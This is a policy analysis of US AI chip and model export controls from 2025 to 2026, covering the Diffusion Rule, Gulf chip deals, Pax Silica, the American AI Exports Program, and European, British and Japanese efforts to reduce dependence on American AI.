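In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which set terms for nearly the whole world by putting countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy as many chips as they liked. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained shut out. All other countries, including Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, were in a middle group, each with a national cap.

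Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the cap for each country as a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million for 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of the time, has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country could import roughly 50,000 of them. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and didn't count towards the cap.

A government could double its cap to 100,000 chips by signing an arrangement with Washington. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), these arrangements would align the country's export controls, clean energy and technology security efforts with those of the United States. In return, the country could buy another 50,000 chips, which would cost about $1.5 billion at $30,000 each. This permission was valuable to a country planning a large data centre, but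 had no value to one that would never have reached the first cap.

Companies could gain more than governments. A company from the middle group that met strict security standards could apply for an allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years, more than three times the doubled national cap. The rule's strongest incentive was therefore for data-centre operators to guard their chips, and a country's main AI company could be well supplied without its government changing any policy. The rule also included no described way for a country to join the group of close allies. The Carnegie Endowment article recommended saying openly that countries could move up, to strengthen the American bargaining position and avoid the impression that the policy permanently excluded the developing world.

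The rule drew immediate objections, many from friendly countries. The eighteen favoured countries included only ten of the European Union's twenty-seven members, although goods move freely throughout the EU. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the European Commission argued that the EU was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2025) complained that the rule also treated NATO allies unequally. India and Israel objected to their exclusion from the top group. Nvidia called the rule "sweeping overreach", according to eeNews Europe's *Europe joins protests against Biden’s AI chip sales restrictions*, and the American semiconductor industry's association also protested.

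Anthropic was one American company that supported the rule. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) called the rule essential to competing with China and stopping smuggling, and asked the new administration to strengthen it. Anthropic buys computing power and doesn't sell chips, so it had less to lose than Nvidia.

No foreign government ever had to decide whether to accept these terms in full. On 13 May 2025, two days before the Diffusion Rule was due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule in the meantime, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). But the rule remained in the regulations for another eighteen months, and companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to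 take, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In November 2025 Senator Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to decide whether the press release announcing the change was itself legally a rule. BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster notes that this included the export category for AI model weights.

The episode is better evidence about the resentment caps cause than about whether they give the United States leverage. The published caps offended countries that had done nothing wrong, many of which would never have reached the limit.

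### Chips and investment in the Gulf

The Trump administration preferred to bargain with one government at a time. In March 2025 the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May, the two governments announced a data-centre campus there with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about as much power as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42 would build it and American companies would operate much of it. Reuters reported that the UAE might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. The UAE promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE and to align its national security rules more closely with American ones.

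These deals took a year of intensive high-level talks before Trump's trip, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP doubts that the Commerce and State departments could do the same with dozens of countries at once.

Licences came more slowly than the announcements suggested. According to Bloomberg, the Commerce Department approved the first ones in October 2025, after the UAE had made firmer plans for its own investments, and they did not cover chips for G42. In November the department authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. On a visit to Washington that week, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman raised a Saudi investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion.

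American officials had held back licences until the promised investment looked more certain. But the pledges are hard to take at face value. The Emirati pledge comes to $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the country's annual output. Figures for how much had arrived by late 2026 are hard to find, and any figure would include projects that Gulf funds would have financed anyway. Abu Dhabi has been buying American assets for decades because they earn good returns, and its technology fund, MGX, had already invested in OpenAI in 2024.

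The Gulf monarchies also want things from Washington that have nothing to do with AI, above all weapons and military protection. Business with the president's family is another possible explanation. In May 2025 a company part-owned by the Trumps announced that MGX would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The New York Times investigated the chip deal and the currency deal together that September and found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one for the other.

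In May 2025 Qatar also agreed to an economic partnership with the United States, worth at least $1.2 trillion, more than five times Qatar's annual output. The chip agreement came eighteen months later, and the U.S. Department of Commerce values the exports at tens of billions of dollars. The agreement covers 300,000 chips through 2028. That is three times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed through 2027 under a doubled cap, although trusted companies could have imported more beyond that cap. The published conditions concern only the security of the chips and who uses them, and the announcement mentions no change in Qatar's foreign policy.

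The Carnegie Endowment article had urged a harder bargain, in which the Gulf states would stop investing in China's AI and chip industries in exchange for American chips. It also warned that a hurried administration might trade a strategic technology for something minor, such as larger purchases of soybeans. Washington obtained more than that from the Gulf deals, but most of what it is known to have gained since May 2025 is money and better security for the chips, and neither required a Gulf ruler to take a position he disliked. G42's earlier break with its Chinese suppliers, made in return for fewer chips, remains the more impressive political result.

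### The threat over digital taxes

On 25 August 2025 Trump threatened on his social network to raise tariffs on goods from countries that kept digital taxes or rules that he said discriminated against American technology companies, and to restrict exports of American chips to those countries. Britain, France, Italy and Spain taxed the local revenue of large internet companies at 2% or 3%.

Those governments kept their taxes that autumn. In October the lower house of the French parliament voted to double France's rate to 6%, though such a vote doesn't change the law by itself. The European Commission fined Google almost €3 billion in September under its competition rules. The United States did not cut off anyone's chips. BIS singled out five countries for new licences in November 2026, but none of the four European countries was among them. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale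 of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the five present a "higher-than-normal risk" of passing chips on to others.

Britain's tax brings in about £800 million a year. Losing American chips would cost the country far more, so its refusal suggests that ministers thought a cut-off very unlikely or feared that giving in would invite further demands. They had good reason to doubt the threat, because carrying it out in Europe would have meant giving up large sales. Four days before Trump's post, the EU had told Washington it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

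Tariff threats had worked better. Canada dropped its own digital tax in June 2025, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, and chips played no visible part. In December 2025 the United States suspended a technology agreement with Britain, partly because of Britain's digital tax, according to press reports. The agreement covered cooperation in AI, quantum computing and nuclear power but did not include a promise of chips, so the suspension did Britain little harm at first.

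Such threats also carry a commercial risk. *America's AI Export Strategy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, supports exporting American AI but warns that dismissing other countries' right to tax and regulate may push them towards Chinese suppliers. It recommends that Washington object only to measures that discriminate.

### Export controls in trade agreements

Several governments agreed in 2025 and 2026 to follow American export policy. In the joint statement that contained its $40 billion of chip purchases, the EU also committed to work towards security requirements like the American ones, to keep technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The United States promised only to try to facilitate the chip exports once those requirements were in place.

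Malaysia went further in a trade agreement signed in October 2025. It agreed to align itself with American export controls, including those the United States imposes on its own, and to stop Malaysian companies from undermining them by selling goods that American firms are barred from selling. This was a real political concession, because Malaysia trades heavily with both the United States and China and tries to avoid choosing between them.

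Tariffs are the obvious explanation for both agreements. Each government was negotiating over the duties its exporters would pay in the United States, and exports to America matter far more to either economy than access to GPUs. Chip leverage is a little more plausible as an explanation for an earlier step by Malaysia. In May 2025 the United States seemed ready to impose chip controls on Malaysia and Thailand, as the Carnegie Endowment article noted. In July Malaysia began requiring a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. The requirement was a small burden for Malaysia, and it addressed the specific complaint behind the expected controls.

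Malaysia signed a promise to follow American controls, but a year later, in November 2026, BIS put it on its list of five countries that need licences. Officials may well have had evidence that chips were still leaking. Other governments will nevertheless notice that Malaysia lost easier access after making the promise. In the bargaining inequality, Malaysia's experience raises q, the chance of losing access even after complying.

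### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of friendly countries that promise to cooperate in securing the supplies AI depends on, from minerals and energy to chips. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed first. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, and India a month later. Germany and the EU signed in June, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a Berlin research institute. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) reported on 25 June that the State Department had announced further initiatives to enlarge the project.

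Anthropic's two best models were still unavailable to most foreigners that day. The EU had sought a guarantee that its members would keep their access to American AI, but it didn't get one. Washington's reluctance is understandable because a guarantee would give up its ability to threaten to cut off access. But in Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger's model, a dominant country can be better off making this kind of binding promise.

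The EU's decision to join anyway is weak evidence of American influence, because the members gave up little and European governments have their own reasons to worry about minerals and chips. Membership has brought limited protection. Singapore was among the first to sign, and eleven months later it was on the BIS list of countries that need licences.

More recently, the initiative has added some modest projects. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported on 3 December that the United States and nine partners had signed a San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains. The plans include a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, but it is unclear how governments will finance and monitor them. The fund would be enough for about 8,000 AI chips at $30,000 each, which is too few to change which American requests a government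 can refuse.

### How the American AI Exports Program works

Unlike Pax Silica, which is about supplies, the American AI Exports Program is about sales. Trump created it in July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set it up. The department missed that deadline. It took applications from April to June 2026 and received 78. Officials said this exceeded their expectations, but GPPi cites a Politico report in which former Commerce officials said they had expected far more.

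In the first round, each package had to cover the whole stack. At least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, and the AI models should come from American-owned and American-controlled companies. No member may be Chinese or under Chinese control, and no package may contain a Chinese open-weight model such as Qwen or DeepSeek. The Commerce Department can make an exception for a foreign "national champion", but only in its home country. For example, the French AI developer Mistral could supply the model in a package for France if American partners supplied the layers below.

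These conditions address the objection that buyers of American chips will use them to run Chinese models. They could also give Washington bargaining power. GPPi suggests that American officials might make access to restricted chips depend on buying American technology throughout the stack, or offer help on other matters to a country that picks an American package over a Chinese one. Neither is an announced policy. The call for proposals contained little about which countries mattered most and no clear criteria for choosing among applicants, which GPPi thinks leaves room for favouritism.

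On 16 November 2026 the department named the first 33 consortia. Besides faster licence reviews and help from diplomats, they can apply for money from two federal lenders. These are the Export-Import Bank (EXIM) and the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), according to *Promoting the Stack*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS. EXIM has launched ExportAI, an initiative it expects could unlock billions of dollars in financing. The department is also setting up a National SI Center, which the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026) describes as the main national gateway for these exports.

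The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its new licence rule for Brazil and the four Asian countries on the same day the department named the consortia. BIS says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A minister in Jakarta considering an American package would have seen two conflicting announcements, though the rule exempts companies with American headquarters, which include many of the likely suppliers.

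### Does the programme change what companies sell?

*It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, rather than merely approve deals the industry would pursue anyway. If a company would have sold to Indonesia without help, the government gains no influence by helping. It may still claim the deal as a diplomatic success, as GPPi also warns.

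There is a lot of evidence for this criticism. IFP reports that in 2025 American companies already accounted for more than half of the money invested in AI data centres outside the United States and directly operated more than a quarter of those sites. Salesforce, one of the 33, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’*), so it can find foreign government customers by itself.

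US government loans are also too small, compared with private spending, to steer companies very far. EXIM and the DFC have about $305 billion for the next six years. That is around $51 billion a year, less than 8% of the $650 billion that the largest American cloud companies were expected to invest in AI in 2026. The two lenders' money must cover roads, power stations and everything else they support, and EXIM's leaders have signalled that up to $100 billion could go to energy and critical minerals.

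IFP makes the best case for the programme while largely accepting these limits. Companies go first to rich countries with reliable electricity and friendly laws, so they may not reach poorer countries before a Chinese supplier does. A loan guarantee can make a project affordable for a poorer country. Government insurance against war or expropriation can attract private lenders who would otherwise stay away, and an ambassador can sometimes help a company win a public contract it couldn't win alone. IFP would therefore spend most of the money in contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and little of it in Europe or the Gulf.

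The Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba already market an "AI in a box" to customers without much technical skill, according to CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025). It combines Huawei's chips with Alibaba's cloud services and trained models. An American package with financing could win some of these customers. *America has a plan to win the AI export race*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that supports the programme, concedes that well-connected companies have too often captured earlier American schemes for promoting exports.

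Some of the figures cited in favour of government help are weaker evidence than they seem. IFP notes that each dollar the US Trade and Development Agency spent in 2024 was associated with $231 of American exports, but this doesn't show how many of those exports would have happened without the agency, which is the question Winter-Levy and Tawil raise. IFP's proposal to track how soon data centres open, how fully customers use them and whether they renew their contracts is more useful. These measures would reveal announced projects that aren't progressing, such as a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. To find out whether the government's help mattered, one could also compare the 33 chosen consortia with the 45 applicants left out in November, allowing for the likelihood that officials picked the stronger bids.

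The second phase allows single deals, which may make the programme more useful to buyers but less useful to Washington. IFP had asked for this kind of flexibility. But a country that takes only American hardware can add Chinese software later, which the first phase was designed to prevent.

Political demands might undo what the programme gains. IFP says most countries want American technology without depending on America, and it expects many to see long-term partnerships as coercive. It advises officials to talk about solving the customer's problems and avoid the language of dominance. That would be much harder if the United States openly demanded concessions.

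### What a host country can withhold

All these bargains are based on the assumption that the foreign country needs the United States more than the United States needs it. Large data centres abroad make the relationship less one-sided. An American company that runs a tenth of its computing from Abu Dhabi depends on the local government for electricity, building permits and visas for its engineers.

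The economist Raymond Vernon described how bargaining power over mines and oil fields shifts from foreign investors to host countries. Before building, the investor has the stronger position because the host wants the project and the investor can go elsewhere. Once the investor has sunk its money into the project, the host has the stronger position and can raise taxes or rewrite the contract. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain.

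Data centres only partly fit his description. The buildings and power lines stay where they are, but the chips inside lose much of their value within a few years, and the host needs new American ones to keep the site valuable. The company and the US government can therefore bargain again each time a new generation of chips comes out. A mining company lacks this advantage because the ore stays valuable without the company.

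The more of a company's computing a host country holds, the more it can threaten to take away. The Diffusion Rule would have barred American cloud companies with trusted status from putting more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country of the middle group, or more than 25% in the whole group. A hostile host could then have taken away at most 7%. The Carnegie Endowment article proposed abolishing the 7% limit, arguing that the other safeguards were enough. With only the 25% limit, a company could have put all of its middle-group capacity in one country and lost a quarter of its computing in a dispute there. Washington abandoned the rule before either limit applied.

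Quiet pressure from a Gulf state is more plausible than the seizure of a data centre, which some advocates of strict controls fear. Seizure would be a desperate move, because the state would keep the machines but lose future chips, other foreign investors and probably American military protection. It could instead delay a power connection until it got more chips for its national company. It could also rely on its American tenants to lobby for it in Washington, since a company with billions of dollars in Qatar has good reason to oppose sanctions on Qatar. So far this danger is mostly theoretical, and most new computing power still goes to the United States.

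The danger would grow if American companies ran short of places to build at home. The Carnegie Endowment article predicted that the United States would struggle to supply enough electricity for the industry's plans, and named Australia, Canada and Norway as allies with large amounts of power to offer. Building there would carry much less political risk than building in the Gulf, but the companies would still have to consider the wishes of foreign governments.

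Having American companies operate chips abroad gives Washington the most control over who uses them, but also leaves it most exposed to the host government. In Qatar, American companies will operate two-thirds of the chips, so they will be able to cut off a customer within hours. They will also own equipment that is subject to Qatari law and that they can't quickly move.

| Episode | Offered or threatened | Asked for | What the other side did | What else could explain it |
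|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, 2023–24 | Chips and a partnership with Microsoft | Removal of Chinese equipment and investments | Phased out Chinese hardware and gave up its Chinese shares | Commercial interest in Microsoft; another Abu Dhabi firm took over the fund |
| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Double the national chip cap | Alignment on export controls, clean energy and security | Many governments objected; the rule lapsed before it applied | No real test |
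| UAE and Saudi Arabia, 2025 | Licences for advanced chips | Investment in the United States and security rules | Pledged $1.4 trillion and almost $1 trillion | Profitable investments; weapons and protection; ties to the Trump family |
| Qatar, 2025–26 | Up to 300,000 chips | Security checks, after a $1.2 trillion partnership | Accepted | As for its neighbours, a wish for investments and protection |
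| Digital taxes, August 2025 | Tariffs and chip restrictions | Repeal of digital taxes and rules | European governments kept their taxes that autumn | They probably doubted the threat |
| EU trade statement, August 2025 | Lower tariffs and help with chip exports | Chip purchases and similar security requirements | Stated an intention to do both | Tariffs |
| Malaysia, 2025 | Lower tariffs; expected chip controls | Alignment with American export controls | Required permits for chip exports, then signed | Tariffs, for the agreement |
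| Pax Silica, 2025–26 | Cooperation on supplies, with no guarantee of access for the EU | Joint work on supply chains | Many governments joined, including the EU | Their own worries about supplies |
| American AI Exports Program, 2026 | Financing, diplomatic help and faster licences | Purchase of American packages | Too early to tell | Companies might have made the sales anyway |

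## How dependent countries reduce their exposure

A government that buys American AI cannot stop Washington from cutting it off, but it can limit the damage by keeping a substitute ready. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of losing access in any given year, and would lose €20 billion without a substitute and €5 billion with one. The substitute saves €15 billion in one year out of fifty on average, so it is worth about €300 million a year. If the June 2026 order against Anthropic persuaded officials that the risk is 5%, they would value it at €750 million a year.

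A substitute also weakens the threat of a cut-off, even if nobody uses it. Under the inequality p × L > C, a government that sees a 30% chance of a cut-off would concede up to €6 billion to avoid losing €20 billion, but only €1.5 billion if the substitute reduced the loss to €5 billion.

### Cheaper precautions

The cheapest precaution is to use several suppliers. A contract with a second American developer was enough to deal with the June shutdown, but it would not help against an order covering all American developers.

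An open-weight model gives more protection because the user keeps the downloaded copy, but running it takes chips and engineers. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, recommends keeping such models as a fallback for when access to American ones stops.

The usefulness of a fallback model depends on the gap between the best AI systems and cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy (2026) calls the "frontier premium" in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. When the gap is small, a ministry could run the Chinese model Qwen and lose little. If progress is fast and the gap is large, Washington has more reason to restrict the best models, so customers are more likely to need a fallback when it is a poor substitute. Users of a Chinese model must also wait for Beijing to allow the next version.

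Domestic cloud companies, such as France's OVHcloud, offer some protection against American sanctions. A sanctions order can't directly compel a French operator to close a customer's account, though an operator with business in the United States may obey anyway. The servers still contain American chips, and some "sovereign" clouds also run American software. Bleu, which belongs to the French companies Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's services from French data centres. If Washington forbade Microsoft to support it, Bleu could keep its servers on but would stop receiving updates and security fixes.

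### National data centres with American chips

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in Bristol in July 2025, cost £225 million. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, an American company, built it around 5,448 Nvidia chips, which TSMC made in Taiwan. The University of Bristol runs the machine, and British researchers decide which models to use on it. An American embargo wouldn't switch it off, but Britain would struggle to get spare parts or build a successor.

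The European Union has a much bigger plan to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", for which the European Commission opened a tender on 30 July 2026, according to Brookings. The tender offers up to €10 billion of public money, about half of it from Brussels, and the Commission hopes to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. According to the Berlin think tank interface, the original plan was for five sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalent chips each, and a €20 billion fund to cover about a third of the capital costs. The public contribution has since halved, while the maximum number of sites has grown.

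At $30,000 each, the chips for seven sites on the original scale would cost $21 billion, or about €18 billion. That is 60% of the planned €30 billion, and most of it would probably go to Nvidia, since no European company makes a comparable chip. The gigafactories would protect European users from losing access to rented computers in Virginia, but they would also make Europe a larger customer for American chips. The full €30 billion is about a twentieth of what five American companies expect to invest in 2026 alone.

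Noetra, a Japanese venture that develops AI models for robots and factories, also depends on American chips. It has 44 investors, and its partners include Sony, Honda and SoftBank. Japanese manufacturers can supply data that American developers lack, but Noetra's planned computing cluster needs about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Brookings suggests that countries like Japan could buy reserve chips together. Ten thousand would cost about $300 million and lose value every year in a warehouse, so it would make more sense to use them for less urgent work and reassign them in an emergency.

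### The price of a leading model

OpenEuroLLM, a group of 20 European research institutions, companies and computing centres, has €37.4 million to develop open models in European languages, according to ITPro's *European AI alliance looks to take on Silicon Valley*. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates that matching the best American models would cost about $500 billion over four years, more than ten thousand times OpenEuroLLM's budget.

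Leicht would spend $275–300 billion, more than half of his total, on about three million Blackwell-class chips and the data centres to hold them. Another $65 billion would go on staff, many of whom the project would have to lure from American laboratories. He sets aside $80 billion to keep voters' support, through electricity subsidies and payments to towns that host data centres. Leicht warns that his numbers "might be off by a lot" but thinks the order of magnitude is right. Spread over four years, the total is about 0.6% of the EU's output each year, so Europe could afford it, but Leicht doubts that its governments would ever agree to it.

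Even this project would need Nvidia's chips. Leicht expects Washington to consider blocking the sale and suggests that the coalition threaten to withhold the chipmaking machines and materials that American companies need. He calls this a "coercion shield".

A cheaper choice is to support a developer that stays some months behind the leaders, as France's Mistral does. Andreas Liebl, who heads Germany's appliedAI Initiative, told The Recursive that large European providers are roughly a year behind their American counterparts. Leicht objects that if Washington hides the best American models, a follower can't learn from them, and if it keeps them on sale, importing is cheaper. But that argument leaves out cut-offs that are temporary or aimed at a single country, during which a model a year out of date could keep a tax office running. Mistral also relies on Nvidia's hardware and on Microsoft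 for money and customers, according to Brookings, so it offers less independence than its nationality suggests.

### Bargaining as a group

Countries can also buy and bargain together. Brookings wants Europe, Japan, South Korea and others to share the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, and to promise to buy each other's AI for hospitals, railways and power grids. Buyers for these services care who controls a system as well as what it costs, so a group of allies could compete for their business without matching Chinese prices. The full programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, but Brookings estimates the most plausible European and national funding at tens of billions.

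The least committed member can undermine a coalition of dependent countries. Leicht expects Washington to offer one country, perhaps Britain, data centres and an exemption from export controls if it leaves the coalition. To discourage members from leaving, he would require them to contribute most of their share of money and staff at the start, with no right to take them back.

Washington may also object to the group's existence. In August Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter telling governments that membership of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain coalition, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with its own. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter. Its immediate target was a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but Brookings points out that the wording could also cover a club of American allies.

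| Option | Cost | Protects against | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several American suppliers | Extra contracts and testing | An order against one company | The United States, at every layer |
| Open-weight models | Usually free to download, but users need chips and engineers | Loss of rented models | American chips; the developer's next version |
| Domestic cloud | The cost of moving data and programs | Orders to American cloud companies | American chips, and sometimes software |
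| Own data centres | £225 million for Isambard-AI; €30 billion planned for the EU's gigafactories | Loss of rented computers | New American chips and parts |
| Own leading model | About $500 billion (Leicht) | Loss of the best American models | About three million American chips |
| Joint buying and bargaining | Several hundred billion dollars for the full programme (Brookings) | Threats against one member at a time | American chips, and unity among members |

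### Responses since June 2026

Winter-Levy writes that less than two weeks before the June order, Anthropic had announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The order cancelled that access a few days before G7 leaders met at Evian, France. *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Europeans arriving there with fresh proof that Washington could switch off their AI tools.

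The leaders discussed giving "trusted partners" access to the best American models, but no agreement followed. The Commerce Department used the same phrase on 26 June, but the organisations that regained access to Mythos were mostly American. Reiners wrote in October that American controls on leading models had only tightened since the summit. This is an overstatement, because Washington lifted the June order two weeks later. However, Washington has not set up a permanent scheme for allied governments.

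The European Commission proposed the EU's main legal response, the Cloud and AI Development Act, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The proposal followed a recommendation in Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. The act was still going through the legislative process on 18 November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), so it is not yet binding. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that month that some members of the European Parliament were pressing for less dependence on foreign cloud providers.

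The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would create four levels of assurance for the cloud services that public bodies buy. *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* (Heiber, 2026) presents the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's view that Europe is walling off American companies from sensitive work. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion, 2026), written for the digital-rights group Open Future, finds the act "likely to preserve the status quo". It criticizes the act for treating dependence as a matter of information security and for narrowing its own reach with a legal test tied to public order. Both complaints could be right if the act shuts American companies out of a few valuable contracts but leaves them nearly all the others.

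Britain has relied more on spending. Its Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies, has up to £500 million, but ministers announced that money in 2025. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, writes of a "wave" of British and EU measures after the shutdown and asks whether they can close a $2 trillion revenue gap with American technology companies. Figures that separate new British money from old are hard to find. Canada's largest commitment, C$2 billion for computing power, dates from 2024.

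In October the EU and Canada were preparing a broad partnership that, according to Reiners, would strengthen their bargaining position and have them explore alternatives to American AI. They could combine strengths such as Canada's electricity and Europe's customers. The partnership would reduce dependence more if each side made a binding commitment to buy from the other, but no such commitment is public so far.

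| Measure | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| G7 access for trusted partners | None | Discussed in June; no agreement |
| EU Cloud and AI Development Act | Not mainly a spending measure | Proposal, not yet law |
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion public, at least €20 billion private hoped for | Tender opened in July |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Announced before the cut-off |
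| EU–Canada partnership | No public figure for AI | No public commitment to joint buying |

Few of these measures have moved anyone's work off American systems. The clearest migration in Europe began earlier and involves office software. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein moved more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft to open-source programs in 2025. It expected to spend €9 million on the switch in 2026 and to save over €15 million a year in licence fees. A determined government can therefore leave an American supplier and even save money, at least where good substitutes exist.

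The wider market has hardly changed. European providers had about 15% of the European cloud market in 2025, according to Synergy Research Group. American companies still took about 75% of cloud spending worldwide in the quarter after the shutdown. Cloud contracts last for years, so it is too early to say that customers have ignored the shutdown.

### The quarrel over digital sovereignty

On 23 June, while foreigners were still locked out of Fable, Jacob Helberg of the State Department published *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* (Helberg, 2026). He imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and a national model, in markets too small to support even one. They would be copying last year's technology while American companies developed the next generation. He argues that countries should instead specialise in what they do best and buy the rest from partners. He notes that the United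 States never built its own 5G equipment maker, but bought equipment from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and services that run on it.

Helberg is probably right that most national champions would lose money. But a government that wants insurance doesn't need its backup to be profitable, and Reiners complains that Helberg never addresses why Europeans want one. In the 5G case, the equipment came from Sweden and Finland, which had never threatened to cut America off. But Washington didn't trust Huawei, and it considered dependence on the company dangerous enough to pay for removing its equipment.

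Reiners still thinks European fears are overblown. Grimm, in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, similarly argues that America has no more control over AI models than over the other software Europe uses, and expects future restrictions to be more precise. Both are persuasive about what officials intended in June, but an accidental cut-off does the same damage as a deliberate one, and good relations with Washington offer less protection against it.

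From the shutdown, Leicht drew the harsher lesson that "no ally can truly rely on American frontier AI". He still prefers deals with American companies to an ambitious European effort to build its own frontier AI. Caffarra's *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) summarises Leicht's later proposal, under which American laboratories would provide the models and European manufacturers would provide factories, data and expertise. Governments would encourage joint ventures and relax rules on industrial data. Each side would then depend on the other too much to break the agreement.

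Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist who campaigns for a European technology stack, calls this "further capture". In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI* (Caffarra, 2026), she argues that the side with better alternatives takes most of the profit. A factory that has rebuilt its work around one company's model no longer has a good alternative, and she thinks long-term contracts are almost never enforceable once circumstances change. She compares the offer to app stores, where European developers expected fair terms because the stores needed apps, but became some of the millions of sellers facing only two buyers.

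Whether Leicht or Caffarra is right depends partly on how easily a factory could change models. A factory that keeps its own data and regularly tests a second model can threaten to leave its American supplier, which makes Leicht's partnership look reasonable. Caffarra's warning applies if the supplier holds years of records about how the factory works. In DoorDash's experience, most models were replaceable almost at once and one needed six months, which suggests that models are still fairly easy to change. But a car plant would have to test a replacement much more carefully than a delivery company would.

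They also differ about how much the best models matter. Caffarra believes open-weight models are now close enough to the best ones for Europe to build on, which would make a European stack cost far less than Leicht's $500 billion. Leicht expects the best models' lead to become decisive. Neither can settle this yet, so a government that is unsure has good reason to start with the inexpensive protections.

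### Could Washington guarantee access?

Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington in June to sign the Pax Silica declaration, and his main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models. Reiners reports that Viola returned without even an informal promise of access. France had obtained an informal assurance that the EU would not have to copy American controls on chipmaking equipment, such as the machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

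Whether a guarantee reduces Washington's leverage depends on its terms. In the earlier example, a cut-off would cost the country $10 billion, and the chance of one was 30% after refusing (p) and 20% after complying (q), so a concession was worth $1 billion. If Washington credibly promises not to cut off countries that cooperate, and q falls to 5%, the concession is worth $2.5 billion, so the promise increases American leverage.

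Europeans want access to American AI even when they refuse American demands, for example when they keep taxing Google. An unconditional guarantee would make Washington less likely to cut them off for refusing, so the threat would lose its force. On present evidence Washington would give up little leverage, since European governments kept their digital taxes in autumn 2025 after Trump threatened their chip supply. It might give up much more in ten years if hospitals and armies can't work without American models, which is a reason for Washington to hesitate and for Europe to ask for a guarantee now.

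No American government will promise to keep selling a model it considers dangerous, but Washington could promise that allied customers will lose a model only when Americans do. That would rule out using access as leverage in a trade dispute, but it would not have kept Fable running in June, when everyone lost it. A promise of ninety days' notice, except in an emergency, would help in some other cases by giving most customers time to change models.

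The harder problem is making any promise believable, and Malaysia's experience won't reassure other buyers. A president can withdraw an informal assurance overnight, and a successor can drop an executive agreement. Congress could require the Commerce Department to get congressional approval before restricting sales to named allies, but the law would also have to limit the president's emergency powers, which are the legal basis for most American sanctions. Companies can offer refunds for lost service, but they can't promise to disobey an export order.

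An allied government could trust a guarantee of access to an American model more if it held a copy. The developer could place one in a data centre that the government controls, with permission to keep using it during a cut-off. The copy would become outdated, as installed chips do, and the developer would worry about theft. But the ally could keep using the model for the months it needed to find a replacement, without relying on anyone's promise.

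Europe could also rely on America's need for its products. Only ASML makes the machines used to produce the most advanced chips, and Winter-Levy considers such chokepoints valuable in almost every future he examines. Brookings would rather Europe left the threat unspoken, because open pressure could provoke the confrontation Europe wants to avoid. The foreign direct product rule also covers some of this equipment, so Washington could retaliate against the companies that make it.

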